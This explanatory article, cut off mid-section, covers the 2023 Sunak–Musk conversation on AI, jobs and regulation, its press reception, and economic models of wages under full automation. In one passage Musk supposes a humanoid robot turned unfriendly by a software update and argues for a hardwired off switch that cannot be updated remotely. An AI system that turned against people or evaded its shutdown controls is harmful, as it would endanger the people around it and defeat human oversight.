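# Rishi Sunak and Elon Musk's 2023 conversation on AI and the end of work

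## What was the event, and what did Sunak and Musk say?

On 2 November 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister of the United Kingdom, interviewed the entrepreneur Elon Musk about artificial intelligence (AI) on stage at Lancaster House, a government mansion in central London. They talked for most of an hour about safety rules, China, robots, schools and start-up companies. Most of the headlines came from one exchange, in which Sunak asked what AI would do to people's jobs and Musk answered that "there will come a point where no job is needed". Sunak told him that work gives people meaning.

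The interview was the last event of the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting on the risks of AI. Sunak's government held the summit on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre in the Second World War. On the first day, 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed the Bletchley Declaration, a communiqué on AI's potential to cause "catastrophic" harm. Seal (2023) reports in *Elon Musk says AI regulation ‘will be annoying’* that the delegates disagreed about whether to worry about threats to humanity as a whole or about more immediate problems such as discrimination and misinformation.

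Sunak, a former investment banker with a business degree from Stanford, had spent months pressing for Britain to lead the world on AI regulation. Musk ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and a year earlier he had bought the social network Twitter, which he renamed X. *Elon Musk Tells Rishi Sunak AI Will Eliminate the Need for Jobs* (Henshall, 2023) recounted that Musk was a founding co-chair of OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, and contributed part of its original $1 billion. He left in 2018, citing a conflict of interest with Tesla, though a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times as *AI will render all jobs obsolete, Elon Musk tells AI safety summit* attributed his departure to clashes over safety. In 2023 he signed a public letter calling for a pause in advanced AI development, and in July he launched his own AI company, xAI. Critics suspected he had wanted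 the pause so he could catch up.

Hours before the interview, Musk posted a cartoon on X mocking the summit, with the comment "Sigh." In it, figures representing the UK, the US, Europe and China warn of the danger of AI while privately thinking about how to build it first.

### The room, the cameras and the questions

Reporters who covered the event agree that the interview took place at Lancaster House in London. Smout and James, writing for Reuters that evening, described a small stage in a gilded room there, and Henshall wrote that Sunak travelled back to London after closing the summit. Some accounts get the location wrong. The Spectator Australia's *Elon and Rishi’s unseemly love-in* (2023), for instance, has the two men meeting at Bletchley Park. Smout and James reported an audience of "dozens" of business leaders and journalists, while Villegas (2023), in *Elon Musk tells Rishi Sunak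 AI will reach 'a point'*, gave more than 300 business leaders.

No one outside the room saw the conversation live. Television cameras were kept out, and Sunak's office, Downing Street, filmed it. The video went up on Musk's platform, X, later that evening, at 9pm according to City AM's *X owner Elon Musk tells PM Rishi Sunak AI will eventually mean*. The New Statesman reported that X had exclusive broadcast rights and that other channels were told to take their footage from there. At the press conference that closed the summit, a reporter asked Sunak whether he had avoided a livestream for fear of what Musk might say. Sunak did not answer the question but said he was "delighted" Musk had taken part, The London Economic reported.

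Reports contradict each other on whether journalists could ask questions. An agency story in the Lokmat Times (2023), which relied on CNN, said the conversation was opened "to questions from journalists". The New Statesman's writer, who was in the long gallery at Lancaster House, wrote that the press sat in the back rows and had no chance to ask anything. A Sky News report reproduced by Newsio (2023) also said that journalists could attend but not ask questions, although business leaders could ask them. The first-hand accounts should be preferred. IoT World Today's *Elon Musk Calls AI Force for Good at AI Safety Summit* noted that there were questions from the floor, and the mistake may have come from attributing these to the journalists present.

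The exact wording is also hard to check. The fullest published text is a transcript that the magazine Skeptic printed in June 2024. Its editors say they made "minor edits for clarity", but some of the changes are more than minor. In the transcript, Musk says he was "somewhat concerned for quite a while" about AI, whereas Henshall quoted him as calling himself "somewhat of a Cassandra", after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed. The transcript also stops well before the end of the conversation, and omits the remarks on robots and start-ups and Sunak's best-known line. The evidence for those passages is newspaper reports and a set of clips from the recording on Dailymotion, with an automatic transcript.

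### The exchange about jobs

Sunak brought up jobs. He said the subject came up most when he talked to people about AI, more than the safety questions he and Musk had just discussed. He said people wanted to know whether they and their children would have jobs.

Sunak gave his own answer first, saying that AI was already creating jobs in new companies and that firms were using it "more as a co-pilot versus replacing the person", so that a human stayed in charge and did the work better. He said earlier technological revolutions had also changed the labour market, citing a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study for his figure that "something like 60 percent" of jobs had not existed forty years before. Since nobody could predict the new jobs, he thought his task was to build an excellent education system, both in schools and through retraining at any point in a career, which should give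 people the skills to keep up. He acknowledged that jobs were "still a concern".

(A longer version of the co-pilot remark, in which Sunak calls AI a tool that helps almost everybody work "better, faster, quicker", appears in Villegas's report as part of the conversation with Musk. It seems to come from the speech with which he closed the summit at Bletchley a few hours earlier. IFOW's *AI as Co-Pilot?* (2023), a response from the Institute for the Future of Work, a British research body, took issue with what he had said about work in that speech.)

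Musk's reply was about a later stage, and did not dispute any of this as a description of 2023. "I think we are seeing the most disruptive force in history here," he said. He predicted that for the first time there would be something smarter than the smartest human, and that at some point no job would be needed. People could still have one "for personal satisfaction, but the AI will be able to do everything". If he is right, Sunak's policy of retraining will help only as long as employers still need people for some work. Musk gave no date on stage, saying it was "hard to say exactly what that moment is".

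Several outlets misquoted the first sentence. PTI's *UK PM Rishi Sunak, Elon Musk discuss AI job threats, robotic 'friends'* (2023) quoted Musk as saying "the most destructive force in history", and GZERO Media's *OK, Doomer* (2023) also used "destructive". The automatic transcript of the recording has "disruptive", as do Skeptic, the Financial Times and Bloomberg. The error changes the meaning considerably, because Musk was answering a question about labour markets, where "disruptive" is the ordinary word for a technology that upends an industry. GZERO Media contrasted "destructive" with his remark that AI would be a "force for good", which turned a forecast about employment into a warning of catastrophe.

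"I don't know if that makes people comfortable or uncomfortable," Musk went on, and the business audience laughed. Earlier in the conversation, he had compared AI to a magic genie as a caution, since stories about genies "don't end well" and people should be careful what they wish for. He now used the genie to stand for plenty as well, without the usual limit of three wishes, and called this "both good and bad". He said one of the challenges of the future would be "how do we find meaning in life" when a genie can do everything. Musk therefore raised the problem of meaning himself, though reports often present it as Sunak's objection.

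Musk then turned to economics. New technologies tend to follow an S-curve, with a slow start, a steep middle and a levelling off, and Musk expected AI to stay on the steep part for a long time. He said, "We won't have universal basic income. We'll have universal high income." A universal basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, enough for a minimum standard of living, whereas Musk was promising that everyone would live well. He called the result "an age of abundance", with no shortage of goods and services.

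*Elon Musk says AI will create a future* (Taylor, 2023) summed this up as a utopia in which nobody needs to work "and everybody is paid". In Skeptic's transcript, however, Musk mentions no payment, and no tax or fund that might supply one. He thought AI would be "somewhat of a leveler" because everyone would have access to the genie, and his example was a patient tutor for every pupil. On this reading, the "income" is an abundance of things that cost next to nothing, which is a different proposal from sending people cheques and raises different questions about who owns the genie.

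Musk recommended the Culture novels of the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks for a picture of how such a world might feel. They describe a civilisation in which immensely intelligent machines run almost everything and people live without money or any need to work. Musk thought them by far "the best envisioning of an AI future", and called that future "fairly utopian or protopian" ("protopian" means improving gradually without ever becoming perfect).

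Sunak did not argue. "Universal high income is a nice phrase," he said, and added that part of a government's job was to steer towards that largely positive outcome and help people "between now and then". Musk agreed that it was largely positive, since plenty of jobs are uncomfortable, dangerous or tedious, and the computer would be "happy to do it all". He also partly answered his own question about meaning, saying that a machine can go faster than any runner, but people still race each other at the Olympics and find fulfilment in it. Sunak thought this was a good analogy and moved on to the benefits of AI. He liked the idea of a personal tutor for each child, and described a plan to put AI on the government's website so that someone who had lost a passport five hours before a flight could ask what to do. Musk's own example was companionship, which Sunak called "a surprising answer". Musk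 said an AI that remembered every conversation could become "a great friend", and would be good for one of his sons, who has trouble making friends.

Skeptic's transcript ends there and omits the reply that reporters remembered Sunak for, which appears in the clips: "I'm somebody who believes work gives you meaning." Sunak said work is a good thing and gives people purpose, and asked, if a large chunk of it goes, "where do you get that drive, that motivation, that purpose?" He pointed out that Musk himself worked long hours. Forrest (2023), in *Sunak clashes with Elon Musk*, reported that Musk joked in reply that working at three in the morning often required a suspension of disbelief, because he would catch himself thinking, "I can just wait for the AI to do this".

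The clips and most news reports put Sunak's reply right after "no job is needed", as though he had objected immediately. Given where the transcript breaks off, it more likely came later, after he had praised the phrase about high income and accepted the comparison with sport. "Clashes" is too strong a word for this exchange. Henshall's description of a prime minister who "expressed discomfort" in an otherwise amiable conversation fits the recording better.

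Sunak returned to the subject of work when he said he wanted Britain to have more people like those in Silicon Valley, who are "unafraid to give up the security of a regular pay cheque" to start a company and are comfortable with failing. Musk agreed that a failed first start-up should not end a career, and said that founders who take high risks need high rewards. Sunak responded by mentioning Britain's low capital gains tax. The opposition Labour Party attacked the pay-cheque remark that evening.

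### The exchange about risk

Sunak had opened by asking why Musk had been urging caution about AI for about a decade when he had also done as much as anyone to push technology forward. Musk said that he had watched OpenAI's language models improve from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and that anyone who extrapolated from this progress would arrive at intelligence far beyond the human level. He still thought AI would "most likely" have a positive effect and be a force for good on balance, but he put the chance of a bad outcome at "not zero percent" and said people should try to reduce the downside. Speaking "as a technologist", he said there was sometimes too much optimism about technology.

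On the day of the interview, Sunak had announced an agreement on testing AI models. According to The Week's *When Rishi met Elon*, it allowed "like-minded governments" to assess eight leading companies' models before release. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta were among the companies that signed. The Irish News described the agreement as a commitment by the firms not to release models until they had been tested for safety. But the agreement was voluntary, and on stage Sunak said only that "ideally, governments should be doing safety testing of models before they're released". Testing before release has continued on a voluntary basis, and by February 2026 the UK's AI Safety Institute, which Sunak launched on the day of the interview, had access agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and moved it into the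 new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet in July 2026.

Musk supported the idea. He said most software does not endanger the public, and an app crashing on a phone does little harm. But he saw a role for government with "digital superintelligence", meaning AI more capable than the most capable humans at almost every mental task. He often dealt with regulators through his car, rocket and satellite businesses, and claimed to disagree with less than one percent of regulations. He said people in Silicon Valley who had never dealt with a regulator feared that rules would be annoying. He agreed that they would be, but said "having a referee is a good thing" and that nobody proposes playing a match without one.

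Sunak then asked whether governments could build up expertise fast enough. Musk gave some figures for how quickly AI was improving and said that governments were not used to that speed. He added that even without firm rules or the power to enforce them, a government could do a lot by understanding the technology and telling the public about its concerns. Sunak replied, "Hopefully we can do better than that."

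Sunak and Musk agreed about China. Sunak had been criticized for inviting the Chinese government to the summit, including by Liz Truss, his predecessor and fellow Conservative, who was "deeply disturbed" by it. Musk called the invitation essential. He said the objection he heard most often to regulating AI was that China would ignore the rules and take the lead, so without China the exercise was "pointless". He also said that he had spent much of a visit to China earlier that year talking to its leaders about AI safety, and that they took it seriously.

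Musk was less sure about open source, where a model is published so that anyone can run or alter it. Sunak said that bad actors can use such models, but that many people think they are vital for innovation. Musk thought open models were six to twelve months behind closed ones, which might be an acceptable gap. But he expected them to approach human-level intelligence eventually and perhaps pass it, and said, "I don't quite know what to do about it". He admitted to a slight bias in favour of openness, because outsiders can at least look inside the models. But he said they would find "a gigantic file of inscrutable numbers", which nobody can read like ordinary code, so they would have to run a model to see what it does. Sunak took this as a reason for governments to examine models during training and before release.

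Musk later said that a car cannot follow anyone upstairs, but a humanoid robot can chase a person anywhere, and one day it might get a software update and turn unfriendly. His remedy, quoted most fully in Euronews' *Elon Musk and Rishi Sunak discuss 'disruptive force' of AI* (2023), was a "hardwired local cut-off that you can't update from the Internet". If the off switch is software that someone can change remotely, whoever or whatever corrupts the robot can disable the switch too. A spoken keyword, for example, could put the machine into a safe state. Sunak remarked that films on this theme all end with a person turning the machine off, and a Reuters report carried by TechCentral added that delegates at Bletchley had discussed physical off switches that same day.

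The day before the event, at Bletchley on 1 November, Musk told reporters that AI was "one of the existential risks that we face" and "potentially the most pressing one", as The National (2023) reported. An existential risk here is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. He added that it was not clear to him whether people could control something far more intelligent than themselves. When Sky News asked him there whether AI was still a threat to humanity, he replied, "It's a risk," according to a report carried by Newsio (2023). Just before he flew to Britain, he had told the podcaster Joe Rogan that AI could pose an existential risk if it became "anti-human", as LBC's *Elon Musk* (2023) reported. The word "existential" does not appear in Skeptic's transcript of his conversation with Sunak, and press reports of the later part do not quote him using it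 on stage.

DatacenterDynamics reported that on stage Musk "stopped short of predicting the destruction of civilization", though he had done so in April. Euronews quoted him as saying that digital superintelligence "does pose a risk to the public", while Skeptic printed the words as a question, "does it pose a risk to the public?" The Euronews version fits better with what follows and is probably closer to what he said. Musk's milder tone on Thursday evening did not contradict his remarks on Wednesday. A person can think that AI will most likely turn out well and also that it is the most pressing threat to human survival, if the small chance of failure means extinction. At Lancaster House he said that the chance of failure was above zero, but did not say what failure would mean.

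## How was the conversation received?

British commentators wrote much more about Sunak's manner than about Musk's forecast that no job would be needed, even though unions had complained that same week that the summit was ignoring workers. Many thought it was beneath a prime minister to interview a billionaire on stage, and Labour said Sunak was looking for his next job.

### The interview

Sam Coates, deputy political editor of Sky News, called the talk "one of the maddest events I've ever covered" and complained of "40 minutes of softball questions". The Week quoted both him and Matt Chorley of The Times, who asked why the prime minister was sitting there like the television presenter Gloria Hunniford, "hanging on every word". Zoe Kleinman, who covered the event for the BBC, thought it was one of the most bizarre of her career. According to The Mary Sue's *Why Is British Prime Minister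 Rishi Sunak Cozying Up to Elon Musk?*, she walked back into the newsroom asking what had just happened.

Two political weeklies were harsher. The New Statesman called the interview "fawning" and said it was held entirely on Musk's terms. Sunak had let Musk say that he agreed with the vast majority of regulations, it noted, though less than a month earlier Musk had posted that civilisation was "being slowly strangled to death one regulation at a time". The New European's *Sunak's toadying interview with Elon Musk* pointed out that Sunak never mentioned the cartoon Musk had used to mock his summit that day. A week later, another New European article said the exercise had demeaned the office of prime minister, and its writer could not picture Margaret Thatcher interviewing the chairman of British Airways.

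*Rishi Sunak wanted to impress Elon Musk as he giggled along* (2023), a Sky News analysis available through Newsio, raised a more serious objection than Sunak's loss of dignity: he had hard questions to ask Musk but spent the time promoting Britain as a low-tax country. Musk's satellite company could offer Gaza internet services that Israel had denied it, and could help or restrain Ukraine in its war with Russia, so his business decisions could conflict with British foreign policy.

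In *The banality of Elon's chat with Rishi*, Freddy Gray of The Spectator expressed little indignation about the talk. He found it "amiable and benign" and "essentially banal", much like the conversations everyone had been having about AI all year. But he doubted that it amounted to leadership, because he thought most British people would rather be able to see their doctor.

The complaint that Sunak's questions were soft is fair. He asked sensible ones about regulation and open-source models, but he rarely pressed Musk when an answer was vague.

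### Labour and the career charge

Labour attacked Sunak for praising people in Silicon Valley who give up a regular pay cheque to start a company. Jonathan Ashworth, a Labour frontbencher, asked "How out of touch is Rishi Sunak?" and said the prime minister was wishing people out of their jobs during the worst cost-of-living crisis in memory. *Sunak branded 'out of touch' for saying people should give up pay* (Wingate, 2023) also quotes Sunak calling the change "a tricky cultural thing to do overnight". He said it was an important part of creating an environment for start-ups, but did not tell anyone to resign. The New European made a stronger case against him, arguing that people who can risk a salary usually have something to fall back on, and that Sunak's government had kept cutting the welfare system that everyone else relies on.

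Peter Kyle, Labour's shadow technology secretary, said Sunak had let himself be distracted from the serious issues, "perhaps with one eye on his future career". The Guardian based its headline on this remark, *Labour accuses Sunak of angling for a post-No 10 job* (Stacey, 2023).

The suspicion that Sunak wanted a technology job predated the interview. PoliticsHome's *AI Experts Find Rishi Sunak And Elon Musk Interview "Depressing"*, published before the event, quoted an unnamed Labour shadow minister who called it a promotion of Sunak for a "future job post election on the west coast". People at a fringe meeting in the British Library were speculating about this too. On the evening of the interview, James Moore asked in The Independent whether it could land Sunak the technology job he was "clearly clamouring for". None of them had heard the conversation. They based their suspicion on Sunak's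 love of technology, the likelihood that he would lose the next election, and the example of Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister who became an executive at Meta.

Some of the interview's fiercest critics did not believe the theory that Sunak was using it to seek a job. The New European argued that looking too keen in public puts employers off, that Musk was too erratic to return the favour, and that he was too contentious for any other company to want one of his fans. It concluded that Sunak did the interview because he desperately wanted to. The New Statesman thought he sounded like a job applicant but suspected he was trying to keep his job as prime minister. It cited a King's College London survey in which 40 per cent of Conservative voters who had backed Brexit called themselves "anti-woke", and suggested that Sunak hoped Musk's platform would help him reach such voters.

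Labour continued to criticise Sunak in Parliament. On 15 November Keir Starmer, the party's leader, accused him of "fanboying" (The Independent, *Starmer accuses Sunak of ‘fanboying’ over Elon Musk in heated exchange*). A week later Daniel Zeichner, the MP for Cambridge, told Sunak that "the world cringed" at his welcome for Musk and asked what he had thought he might learn from him. Sunak replied that it was striking that the member for Cambridge, "of all places", did not understand how much technology companies mattered to growth (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions Debate*, 2023). He added that the world had seen Britain taking a lead on a technology that would transform how people live, but did not say what he had learned from Musk.

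Sunak lost the general election of July 2024. In October 2025 he became a paid, part-time senior adviser to Microsoft and to Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, the watchdog on former ministers' jobs, attached conditions to both roles. Until July 2026, two years after leaving office, he could not lobby the British government for either company, approach it on their behalf, or advise them on bids for government contracts. He could advise only on strategy, economics and geopolitics, and could never use privileged information from his time in office.

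The committee's *Advice Letter* on Anthropic (2025) found that nobody could reasonably see Sunak's job there as a reward for what he did as prime minister. He had met the company once, at a round table in May 2023, and the Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made specifically about it. By his own account, Anthropic contacted him after he had stepped down as Leader of the Opposition. He had been closer to Microsoft, whose £2.5 billion investment in Britain he announced in November 2023. Even so, the *Advice Letter* on Microsoft (2025) concluded that nobody could reasonably think he had made specific decisions in anticipation of the role. The committee relied partly on what Sunak told it, though, and because it was checking for conflicts of interest, it had no reason to ask why he had interviewed Musk.

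Sunak later joined Microsoft and Anthropic, so Labour was roughly right about where he would end up. That is weak evidence about his motives in 2023, because AI companies would have wanted a former prime minister who had hosted a world summit on AI whether or not he had been planning for such a job. The details also fit poorly with the theory that the conversation was an audition. Musk owns neither company, and SiliconANGLE's *Former UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak joins Microsoft and Anthropic* (2025) reported that the salaries would go to The Richmond Project, a numeracy charity Sunak founded with his wife. That makes money an unlikely motive, though influence or interest in the work could still have been one.

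Sunak did not move to California either. Ahmed (2026), in *Rishi Sunak is giving advice to CEOs on AI*, wrote that he had "confounded the skeptics" by staying in Parliament and basing his work in Britain. He was still an MP in October 2026. However, his entry in the register of interests, reproduced in OpenRealm's *Rishi Sunak*, includes a fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution, with a stipend for expenses, and ten payments for speeches since April 2025 that total about £1.37 million.

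Matt Clifford, who organised the summit for Sunak, has also gone to Anthropic. He joined in September 2026 to run its relations with governments outside North America, and planned to keep chairing the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body that funds high-risk science. A government department had reviewed the overlap and approved safeguards, but five days after starting he announced that he would give up the chair. The Guardian said senior MPs had forced him out, while Clifford presented it as his own decision (Stan, 2026, *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*). Sunak and Clifford now both work for a company that signed the summit's testing agreement. That is a reasonable basis for concern about how close British AI policy is to the industry, whatever Sunak was thinking when he spoke with Musk.

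### Whether the talk overshadowed the summit

In November 2023 Clifford said the talk was not a summit event, and joked about killer robots. He had a formal case, since the stage backdrop read "Business connect", the name of a government event for companies. But Wingate and other reporters described the interview as the close of the summit, and Sunak had told the BBC it was "great" that Musk had decided to join.

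Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey objected to setting one billionaire's views beside an international agreement. Ed Vaizey, a Conservative peer and former minister, called Musk's inclusion a "pathetic gimmick" and said Sunak was "playing the Mini-Me" to him. Other experts had objected before the talk. Jack Stilgoe, a professor of science and technology policy at University College London, told PoliticsHome that a government interested in serious policymaking would have invited different people, though he acknowledged that ministers had listened to some early criticism of the guest list. Tania Duarte, co-founder of the non-profit We and AI, disliked Sunak's video announcing the event, in which the "10" on the Downing Street door turned into the X logo. "I actually thought it was a joke," she said. A Savanta poll for PoliticsHome found that 55 per cent of the British public thought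 large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy.

Governments had reached the agreements before the interview began, so it could not have damaged them. The agreements included the testing arrangement, an international report on the science of AI under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and a series of further summits in other countries. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, written for the Institute for Government, a think tank, Gill called the conversation "oddly deferential" but put the summit's results near "the upper end of plausible outcomes". Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, quoted in The Week, thought getting China and the United States to sign the same statement was a major achievement.

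The conversation drew attention away from the summit's results, which Sunak had presented at a press conference only hours earlier. Officials were pleased to have Musk's support but annoyed by the headlines.

Musk's support helped Sunak. Gill thought Sunak had "ridden out" the controversy over inviting China, and cited Musk's approval. Musk also defended regulation to an audience that might have expected him to attack it. Seal described him as renewing earlier calls for rules, but Sunak got him to make the case in public at the right moment.

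Politicians in both main parties accepted that ministers had to deal with Musk. One Conservative backbencher told PoliticsHome that the only thing worse than talking to him was not talking to him. The Labour shadow minister who complained about Sunak's future job agreed that the government could not ignore someone so powerful in the field. This is a better argument for a meeting than for an interview on Musk's own platform.

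### Reactions to what Musk said

New Scientist complained that Sunak and Musk talked about abundance but ignored the harm AI was already doing and offered nothing specific on regulation. Musk had supported testing AI before release and fitting robots with off switches, but he did not say what a regulator should forbid.

Unions had been making the same complaint about present harms. In an open letter to Sunak on 30 October, the TUC, the federation of British trade unions, and more than 100 other organisations and experts called the summit "a missed opportunity". They said it focused on remote existential risks while people were already experiencing harms such as "being fired from your job by algorithm". According to FE News, the organisers had not invited the TUC or other union bodies to Bletchley Park.

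The morning after the interview, the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW) published a criticism of Sunak's speech rather than the interview itself. IFOW accepted that AI could be a "co-pilot" for well-paid people with some control over their work, but said employers had used it to take control away from others. A representative of the Communication Workers Union had described postal workers who had to make more deliveries in each shift for no extra pay. A voice artist had lost work to AI models trained on recordings from casting sessions without the artist's consent. These people needed protection in jobs that still existed, which neither Sunak's retraining nor Musk's age of abundance would have provided.

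Work was not on the summit's formal agenda. A commentator in GZERO Media's *UK AI Safety Summit brings government leaders and AI experts together* said the subject "barely got mentioned" there, so it was perhaps good that Musk had raised it, "albeit in an unusual way". Sunak was the one who brought up jobs, but the commentator's point still holds. Newspapers in Ireland, India and the United States reported Musk's prediction, and it reached many people who don't read summit communiqués.

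Other critics questioned Musk's credibility. GZERO Media wrote that he had "long played it both ways", warning about AI while investing in it, and noted that xAI gave its first model, Grok, to a group of testers on the weekend after the summit. It is consistent to build a technology and ask for rules on it, if the rules also bind the builder. Musk's conflict of interest matters more for his jobs forecast, because he sells AI and robots and gains when people believe that machines will do all the work.

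Few people examined Musk's forecast itself, that work would become optional. The New European said somebody had made the same forecast about some technology every decade for a century. It also reported that Musk had promised optional jobs "within a few decades", although he gave no date on stage. The New Statesman pointed out that Sunak never asked where the energy and materials for this abundance would come from. Gray thought Sunak's enthusiasm for AI tutors overlooked the question of why anyone would bother to study once machines were cleverer than every person. Gill complained that Sunak let the claim about optional work "go unchallenged". That is a little unfair, because Sunak did question whether people would be happy without work, though he accepted that work might disappear.

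Emma Parry, a professor at Cranfield School of Management who studies changes in work, gave the fullest expert response that week. The Irish Examiner quoted her criticism in its headline, *Musk ‘sensationalist’ comments on AI taking jobs ‘not helpful’*. She wanted evidence about what workers could expect now, and said AI would not take people's jobs "anytime soon". She expected the first job cuts to come in the middle of organisations, in administration, customer service, analytics and financial services, and urged employers to retrain people. But she also saw "potential for workplaces to be automated completely", and thought Musk's remarks helped people understand how large the changes might be. Musk had given no date for his prediction, so they disagreed less than the headline implied.

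Economists commented later, and not always in response to Musk. In a paper that Fortune (2024) reported the following February, David Autor, a labour economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that, because birth rates are falling, rich countries "will run out of workers before we run out of jobs" unless they greatly change their immigration policies.

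## If AI can do everything, does it follow that no job is needed?

Musk predicted that AI would be able to do every task, that no job would therefore be needed, and that everyone would have a high income. He did not argue for any of these claims at length on stage. Economists have since analyzed what would happen to jobs and pay if machines could do all the work, and their conclusions support parts of his prediction.

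### Can AI do every task?

The best reason to think AI could do everything people can is that the human brain is a physical organ with finite computing power. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) treat work as a large collection of small tasks that differ in how much computing a machine needs to perform them. They model one case in which there is a limit to how complex a task a brain can manage, which growing computing power eventually passes, and another in which there is no limit, so some tasks are always left for people. For the timing of full automation, they use a 2023 estimate by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can perform every task humans can, within 5 to 20 years.

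The economist Pascual Restrepo is more careful than Musk about what it means for a machine to be able to do a job. In *We Won’t be Missed* (2025), he assumes that with enough computing power machines could do any useful work, including physical work through robots. But replacing someone may take so much computing that hiring the person is cheaper. He also responds to the objection that some jobs need a human touch. He imagines an AI therapist that is as good as the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and never tires, and asks whether anyone would insist on a human instead.

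Some jobs would still be needed, because for some services the customer is buying the work of a person. A machine cannot run the Olympic 100 metres as a human being, which Musk conceded when he brought up sport. "Everything" therefore has to mean every task that people judge by its result. Those tasks still make up most of the economy, so it is worth assuming Musk's claim is true and asking what follows.

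### Why people could still find work

Economists argue that a machine doing a job better than a person does not mean that nobody will pay the person. Their reason is comparative advantage, the principle that a producer that is worse than others at everything can still gain by doing the work for which it gives up the least.

Suppose that in an hour a machine can draft 100 contracts or teach 10 lessons, while a person can draft one contract or teach one lesson. Contracts sell for $1 each, so an hour of machine time is worth $100. Each lesson the machine teaches takes six minutes, in which it could have drafted $10 worth of contracts. A person who teaches a lesson gives up one contract, worth $1. Although the machine teaches ten times as fast, a school saves money by hiring the person at any wage below $10 an hour.

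Now suppose companies build so many machines that an hour of machine time costs only $1. A machine-taught lesson then costs 10 cents, and no school will pay a person more than that. The person still has a comparative advantage in teaching and can still find work, but their maximum pay has fallen by 99 per cent.

Whether the teacher is poorer depends on what else has become cheaper. Contracts now cost one cent, so an hour's pay still buys ten. But if bread still costs $2 a loaf, the teacher must now work 20 hours to buy one loaf, when an hour's pay used to buy five. People in this position can live well if machines have also cut the cost of food, land and energy. Otherwise they may be unable to feed themselves even when fully employed. *Why I'm worried about job loss*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues more generally that comparative advantage does not determine "the wages, number of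 jobs, or the distribution of gains".

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2024) makes the best-known optimistic case. He accepts that AI may become better than people at everything. In his example, a unit of computing power can provide $1,000 worth of medicine or $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. A human doctor provides only $200 worth of medicine in the same time, but it still makes sense to leave medicine to her and use the AI for engineering, because computing power is scarce and people don't need any to do their jobs. Smith thinks the scarcity will last, since a richer society will keep finding valuable new uses for AI. He imagines people rich enough to happily pay $300 for a haircut.

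The haircut example is the weak part of this argument. If a machine cuts hair equally well for $5, a barber cannot charge even very rich customers $300 unless they want a human barber.

Smith himself raises the example of horses, which had a comparative advantage in pulling things but were replaced anyway because they took up city land and human time that had become more valuable for other purposes. People and AI both need energy, so the owners of AI could in principle bid its price up beyond what households can afford. Smith replies that chips are the real bottleneck, because the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years while energy prices have changed little. But when he reposted the essay on his blog, Noahpinion, in 2026, he said it could be read as a case for laws to stop data centres from taking too much land and energy, which would mean that well-paid human work depends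 partly on what governments do.

### What the models predict for wages

Korinek and Suh follow wages as machines take over one task after another. They assume that tasks complement each other, so doing more of one is of little use without the rest. Automation raises wages at first, because people concentrate on the tasks that machines cannot do and the whole economy depends on those. Labour stays scarce as long as

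K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ)

where K is the stock of machines and other capital, L is the supply of labour, and Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do. Past that point there are too many workers for the remaining human tasks. Some have to compete directly with machines, and a unit of labour earns only what a unit of capital earns.

With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, labour stops being scarce when machines can do ten elevenths of all tasks, or about 91 per cent. In one illustration, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks, then soon drop by about 85 per cent. So rising pay during most of the transition would not be evidence that pay will hold up at the end.

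Korinek and Suh also simulated four futures. If machines take over a steady 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2 per cent a year and wages keep rising. If machines can do everything within 20 years, growth reaches 18 per cent a year, but wages collapse before automation is complete. If full automation takes only five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth simulation, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of tasks that only people can do. Wages crash, then start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up. The dates depend on the numbers Korinek and Suh chose, so the order of events is more informative than the timing.

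Scarce natural resources make the outlook for wages worse. When Korinek and Suh assume that a tenth of output goes to land or minerals, wages peak after about ten years, even in the steady 1 per cent case. AI that automates research could push wages back up, because better technology makes everyone's work more productive.

Restrepo reaches a more optimistic result. He assumes that computing power keeps growing without limit and that markets are competitive. He distinguishes "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy and food, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, such as crafts and hospitality. Because the supply of human labour is fixed and would otherwise hold back the rest of the economy, machines end up doing all the bottleneck work, though people may work alongside them. Some supplementary work may still be done only by people. In either kind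 of work, a person can earn at most the cost of the computing power that would replace them, the same limit the teacher faced. Since computing power grows and the human workforce does not, the share of national income that goes to wages falls towards zero.

Restrepo nevertheless proves that total wages end up no lower than before AGI. If they were lower, a group of workers could do better by setting up a zone without AGI and producing as they used to. He acknowledges that the proof fails if the zone also needs scarce land or energy, because it would have to compete with the AI economy for them. It also covers only the total, so some workers could still lose heavily. (Restrepo sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic.)

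The two models disagree less than they seem to. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, the wage after full automation equals the wage when machines can do no tasks at all, because workers lose the extra pay they earn when they are scarce and machines are plentiful. Restrepo's baseline is also an economy in which workers use no computing power, so his proof does not rule out a large fall from 2026 wages, which reflect two centuries of working with machines.

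By "no job is needed," Musk probably meant that the economy would manage without human workers, since he added that people could work for personal satisfaction. That is correct in Restrepo's economy, where output would barely fall if everyone stopped working. Musk's claim is wrong if it means that nobody will be able to find work, since people have jobs in both models.

### Sunak's 60 per cent and the creation of new work

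Sunak expected jobs to last for a different reason, that technology creates new ones. The 60 per cent figure he cited is genuine, but it does not cover the 40 years he gave. It seems to come from research by David Autor of MIT and colleagues. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) estimated that roughly 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 had job titles added to the census since 1940, a period of 78 years. An earlier version of the estimate, 63 per cent, appeared in MIT's *The Work of the Future* (2020). *New Frontiers* divides its period into two spans of about four decades, which may be where Sunak's 40 years came from.

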